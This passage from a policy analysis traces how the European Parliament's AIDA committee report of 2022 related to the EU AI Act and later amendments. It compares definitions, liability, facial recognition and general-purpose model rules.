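Members wrote in paragraph 15 that AI could handle only well-specified tasks in "domain-specific niches", such as chess and recognising images. They called it "narrow" or "weak" AI, a tool that gives recommendations and predictions. They described general AI and superintelligence as hypothetical in paragraph 16, and noted doubts about whether either was possible.

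Both paragraphs come largely from Voss's draft. He had used the second to play down fears of machines that "break free from human control". The committee deleted that phrase and added that legislators must deal with harm that AI was already causing, such as racial and sex discrimination. So the two sides differed over present risks, but the final text mostly kept Voss's view of the technology.

That view was already incomplete in 2022. In 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could handle many different text tasks, but the committee's text does not discuss such models. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, almost seven months after the plenary vote. By late 2026 general-purpose models could write software, prove new mathematical theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. AI is no longer confined to niches, and the doubts about general AI are much less justified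 than they were.

AIDA's members concluded from the case studies that the risk lay in how people use AI and not necessarily in the technology itself. A regulator can apply that principle fairly easily to a system built for one purpose, such as sorting job applications. It is harder to apply to a model that a company can sell for thousands of purposes. AIDA finished its work before ChatGPT came out, and its roadmap contains little that is specific to such systems. In a later EPP Group brochure on AIDA, the group's chairman, Manfred Weber, nevertheless credited the committee's members with making sure there would be guardrails for systems "such as ChatGPT".

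### The argument over the AI Act

While AIDA was negotiating its report, Voss was also becoming the Legal Affairs Committee's rapporteur on the AI Act. According to Bertuzzi, he was accused within Parliament of trying to link the two files.

The draft gives the accusation some support, because Voss took sides on several details of the Commission's proposal. He preferred a European AI Board to a "costly new EU Agency for AI". He wanted to revisit the requirement that training data be "complete and free of errors". He thought developers' own risk assessments, backed by market surveillance and later enforcement, would be a robust enough control. He also favoured exempting AI that businesses sell to other businesses.

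The committee took most of this out or weakened it. Ibán García del Blanco, who led for the S&D in AIDA, and four other MEPs tabled an amendment to the paragraph on the AI Board. The final text omits both the preference for a board and the exemption for sales between businesses. Members kept the self-assessments but added third-party checks. They wrote that error-free training data is "very difficult or near impossible to achieve" but did not ask for a change to the proposed rule.

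Police use of facial recognition, which the Commission's proposal restricted, was the most sensitive point. Voss had called for police to make full use of digital technologies against serious crime, including "real-time facial recognition in select locations". The final text endorses AI in general terms as an aid to law enforcement and warns of its misuse, but takes no position on real-time facial recognition. That question remained to be settled in the AI Act. On the day of the plenary vote, Benifei, by then IMCO's co-rapporteur, said the S&D would keep fighting to prevent biometric recognition in public spaces.

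Voss did win approval for his text on the risk-based approach, regulatory sandboxes and AI in law enforcement, as Bertuzzi noted. IMCO had asked for the first two in its own resolution of May 2021, so they were hardly a victory over that committee.

Several parliamentary officials warned against exaggerating the connection between the non-binding report and the Act, on which they expected much tougher negotiations. But others besides Voss also connected the two. Parliament said in its press release on the plenary vote, carried by IEU Monitoring, that the report would "feed into" the work of IMCO and LIBE on the AI Act. Svenja Hahn, Renew's coordinator in AIDA, said it was "crucial to implement the main takeaways" in the Act. Voss's colleagues probably objected less to the link itself than to the positions he wanted to carry over into the Act.

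## What passed from AIDA into the AI Act negotiations

On 21 March 2022, the day before AIDA adopted its final report, IMCO and LIBE held a joint hearing on the AI Act. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022), name one rapporteur for each of the seven committees working on the law. Five of the seven voted in AIDA the next day, all in favour of its report:

- Brando Benifei (S&D), for IMCO
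- Dragoș Tudorache (Renew), for LIBE
- Axel Voss (EPP), for JURI
- Eva Maydell (EPP), for ITRE
- Susana Solís Pérez (Renew), for the environment committee

The other two were Marcel Kolaja for CULT and Josianne Cutajar for the transport committee. Thirteen MEPs besides the two chairs spoke at the hearing, and seven of them voted in AIDA the following day.

The overlap with IMCO as a whole was smaller. At least five of AIDA's 33 voters appear on the attendance list as IMCO members: Benifei, Svenja Hahn, Christel Schaldemose and Kim Van Sparrentak, plus Kosma Złotowski as a substitute. The number is probably higher, because the list covers only those who came to that meeting.

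These members could use what they had learned in AIDA in the negotiations. But the political groups would probably have given many of them the same jobs even without AIDA. Voss had written Parliament's report on AI liability before AIDA began, and groups tend to assign their AI specialists to any work that involves AI.

Voss's adviser Kai Zenner also worked on both texts. His slides *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, from about the time the Act was published, describe AI in almost the same words as paragraph 12 of AIDA's report. In them he also doubted that machines would ever "break free from human control", the phrase AIDA's members had deleted from Voss's draft. He ended with an AI strategy for the EU whose seven parts match those of AIDA's roadmap. He evidently still saw most of that roadmap as work to be done after the Act.

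In public, participants have mostly praised AIDA in general terms, as Weber did, and have said little about particular clauses. In *AI Act in progress*, Sickinghe asked Zenner about the Act's main accomplishments. Zenner credited the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as an inspiration and did not mention AIDA. The interview was short and dealt mostly with deepfakes, copyright and the challenges of implementing the Act, so the omission is only weak evidence about AIDA's influence, and comparing the texts reveals more.

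### What the Commission had already proposed

Many of AIDA's recommendations for the AI Act were already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, eleven months before AIDA's final vote. These included strict rules for high-risk systems, regulatory sandboxes, automatic logs of what a system does, and human oversight. Like AIDA's recommendation of "stop buttons", the proposal required that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar. It also required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system.

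The Commission set out a risk-based approach, record-keeping and human oversight in its White Paper of February 2020, before AIDA existed. AIDA's members acknowledged this in paragraph 131 of the European Parliament report, where they agreed with the White Paper's call for a risk-based law. AIDA's hearings began seven months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so they could in theory still have influenced the proposal. AIDA's scheme distinguished high-risk from low-risk uses, while the Commission's had four levels, from banned practices down to systems with no new obligations.

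The EU has since postponed several of these provisions through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it entered into force on 27 July. Most of the high-risk rules, including those on logs and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software for sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Member states also have an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to get at least one sandbox running, according to the European Parliament timeline.

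### The definition of AI

The definition of an AI system determines which products the Act covers at all. It changed at almost every stage.

| Stage | What counts as an AI system |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Software that uses a technique on an attached list and produces outputs for human-defined objectives |
| AIDA report, March 2022 | Machine-based systems with human-defined objectives and varying autonomy; the law should take inspiration from the OECD |
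| Council position, December 2022 | A system with some autonomy that infers how to reach its objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | A machine-based system with varying autonomy that produces outputs for explicit or implicit objectives |
| AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | A machine-based system with varying autonomy that may adapt after deployment and infers from its input how to produce outputs |

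The Commission had already based much of its wording on the OECD's 2019 definition, but it added a list of techniques that included machine learning, systems built on logic or expert knowledge, and statistical methods. Under the last category, a fairly ordinary statistical program could have counted as AI. The Commission wanted the power to update the list as the technology changed.

In paragraph 132, AIDA's members saw value in taking the OECD's concepts and terminology "as inspiration for the definition of AI in legislation", arguing that this would give the EU an advantage in shaping international rules. They offered no legal text and did not mention the Commission's list. Their description of AI in paragraph 12 resembles the OECD's 2019 wording, but they did not present it as a definition for the Act.

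By then the committees that could change the text were already debating the definition. IMCO and LIBE members discussed how broad it should be at the hearing on 21 March, judging by Agence Europe's headline, *MEPs seek to strike a balance on definition of artificial intelligence systems*. ITRE debated the Act the same day. Maydell had proposed an internationally recognised definition in her draft opinion for ITRE that month, so she could pursue the idea there whether or not AIDA endorsed it.

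IMCO and LIBE settled the definition a year later. Mangin reported in *‘AI Act’, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* that members had agreed to align it with the OECD's, as several political groups and sectoral organisations had requested. Parliament included the new wording in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The new wording dropped the list of techniques. It also dropped the condition that humans define the objectives, which AIDA had kept in its description.

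The OECD then revised its definition in November 2023, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text. Article 3(1) follows the revised version almost word for word. It includes the idea that an AI system "infers" how to produce its outputs, which was also in the Council's position but not in Parliament's.

The EU did what paragraph 132 recommended, using a text written after AIDA voted. AIDA's endorsement may have helped the supporters of the OECD definition, but they had plenty of other support. Zenner counted the alignment among the Act's strengths but cited the definitions in Article 3 as an example of vague drafting. The European Commission has published guidelines to help companies work out whether the definition covers their products. White & Case's list of the Omnibus's main amendments includes no change to the definition.

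### What Parliament and the Council added

Four other parts of the final Act resemble AIDA's recommendations and were missing from the Commission's proposal, or narrower there.

| Subject | AIDA report, 2022 | Commission proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Scoring of citizens by authorities or companies is "not in line with European values" | Ban for public authorities | Ban for public and private actors |
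| AI literacy | Courses for all citizens; better understanding among politicians and authorities | No general duty | Organisations must ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough |
| AI at work | Employers should inform and consult workers before using it | No specific duty to inform workers | Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system |
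| Fundamental rights | The EU should consider mandatory human rights due diligence early in development | No separate assessment by users | Public bodies and some companies must assess the effects before using certain high-risk systems |

Others had asked for the wider ban on social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics, well before AIDA reported. In a joint opinion in June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor pointed out that private companies could also do it and called for a ban on every type. The Slovenian presidency of the Council extended the ban to private actors in a draft of November 2021. Four months later, AIDA's members condemned scoring by companies but did not explicitly ask for a ban, so their paragraph seems unlikely to have added anything.

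AI literacy is a stronger case for AIDA's influence. Parliament introduced a literacy duty in its 2023 position, and the Council's position had contained nothing similar. But IMCO had asked for basic AI training for consumers in its resolution of May 2021, so it did not need to get the idea from AIDA. AIDA wanted the public to understand recommendation systems, targeted advertising and deepfakes, whereas Article 4 of the Act concerns the staff of organisations that develop or use AI. The Omnibus has weakened even that duty, so organisations must now support the development of AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

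On AI in the workplace, AIDA went further than the final Act. Its members wanted employers to consult workers as well as inform them, and wanted workers to be able to ask what data their employer collects, where it is stored and how it is processed. Parliament's 2023 position required employers to consult workers' representatives with a view to reaching an agreement, but the final Act requires employers only to inform them. AIDA was again one of several possible sources, since the Commission had included information and consultation on automated management systems in the directive it proposed in December 2021 on platform work, such as food delivery arranged through an app.

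The Act's fundamental rights assessment also differs from the one AIDA had in mind. AIDA was thinking of the development of AI, and asked the EU only to "consider" a duty. The Act places the duty on organisations that use AI systems, because the effects depend partly on where and on whom they use them. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had recommended mandatory assessments in December 2020, in a study that AIDA cited. More than 100 civil society organisations, led by the digital rights network EDRi, asked for assessments by users in November 2021. EDRi's Sarah Chander was one of the experts at the IMCO and LIBE hearing in March 2022.

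According to Mangin, the rapporteurs and political groups agreed on 29 March 2023 that all users of high-risk systems would have to carry out an assessment. In the final negotiations Parliament accepted a narrower duty, which covers mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Omnibus postponed this duty, along with the duty to inform workers.

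### Recommendations that did not become law

AIDA's most ambitious legal recommendation was strict liability with compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. For other AI systems, members wanted to keep fault-based liability but presume the operator at fault unless it could show that it had met its duty of care. On high-risk systems, AIDA was repeating the position Parliament had taken in its October 2020 resolution on civil liability.

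The AI Act does not deal with compensation, which the Commission left to separate laws. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that was much more cautious than AIDA's plan. It kept fault-based liability but made fault easier to prove. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission postponed a decision on strict liability and compulsory insurance until a later review.

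Two former AIDA members worked on the same file again when Voss became JURI's rapporteur on the directive and Złotowski drafted IMCO's opinion. Voss defended the directive, while Złotowski argued in his January 2025 draft that it was premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

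Part of AIDA's programme became law through the new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024 and member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. AIDA had suggested widening the definition of a product in this way, but IMCO had asked for a review of the old directive in early 2020 and led on the new one together with JURI. The new directive falls well short of the liability AIDA wanted for high-risk AI, because an injured person must still show that the product was defective and insurance is not required.

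The Act also falls short of AIDA's position on outside checks. AIDA's members wanted third-party assessments to complement developers' own, but Zenner noted that such assessments are not mandatory for most high-risk systems. The members also wrote that people should "always" be able to understand an AI system's output and reasoning, though they had conceded three paragraphs earlier that explanations might not be possible in every case. The Act more modestly requires that organisations be able to interpret the output of high-risk systems and lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that affect them.

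### What the Act settled without AIDA's guidance

AIDA had left open whether the police could use live facial recognition. The Commission had proposed banning this in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing children or preventing a terrorist attack. Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban without exceptions, after rejecting an EPP attempt to restore some of them. The data protection authorities had called for a general ban two years earlier, and LIBE's resolution of October 2021 had also opposed automated recognition in public spaces.

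Most governments in the Council wanted the exceptions. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a ban that lets police use the technology to search for certain victims and suspects and to prevent serious threats. Police normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Benifei and Tudorache negotiated this compromise for Parliament, but AIDA's report contained no position for them to defend.

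AIDA contributed even less to the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission had based the Act on the purpose for which a company sells a system. Zenner explained why that did not work for models with no fixed purpose. In one of his examples, OpenAI supplies a model, the software company SAP builds a recruitment tool with it, and the city of Hamburg uses the tool to choose staff. Under the original proposal, SAP and Hamburg would have had most of the duties and OpenAI almost none, even though neither SAP nor Hamburg knows in detail how OpenAI built the model.

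In December 2022, the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In June 2023, Parliament added separate duties for the developers of the underlying models. Under the final Act, those developers must document their models and give the companies that build on them the information they need. Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, including evaluating the models, mitigating systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

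The Act regulates the most powerful models themselves, before anyone has chosen a use for them, whereas AIDA had focused on uses. AIDA came closest to these rules when it asked for evidence of the environmental footprint of "large-scale AI applications". The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models consume.

The EU has since continued in this direction. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, authority over certain AI systems that companies build with their own models. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.
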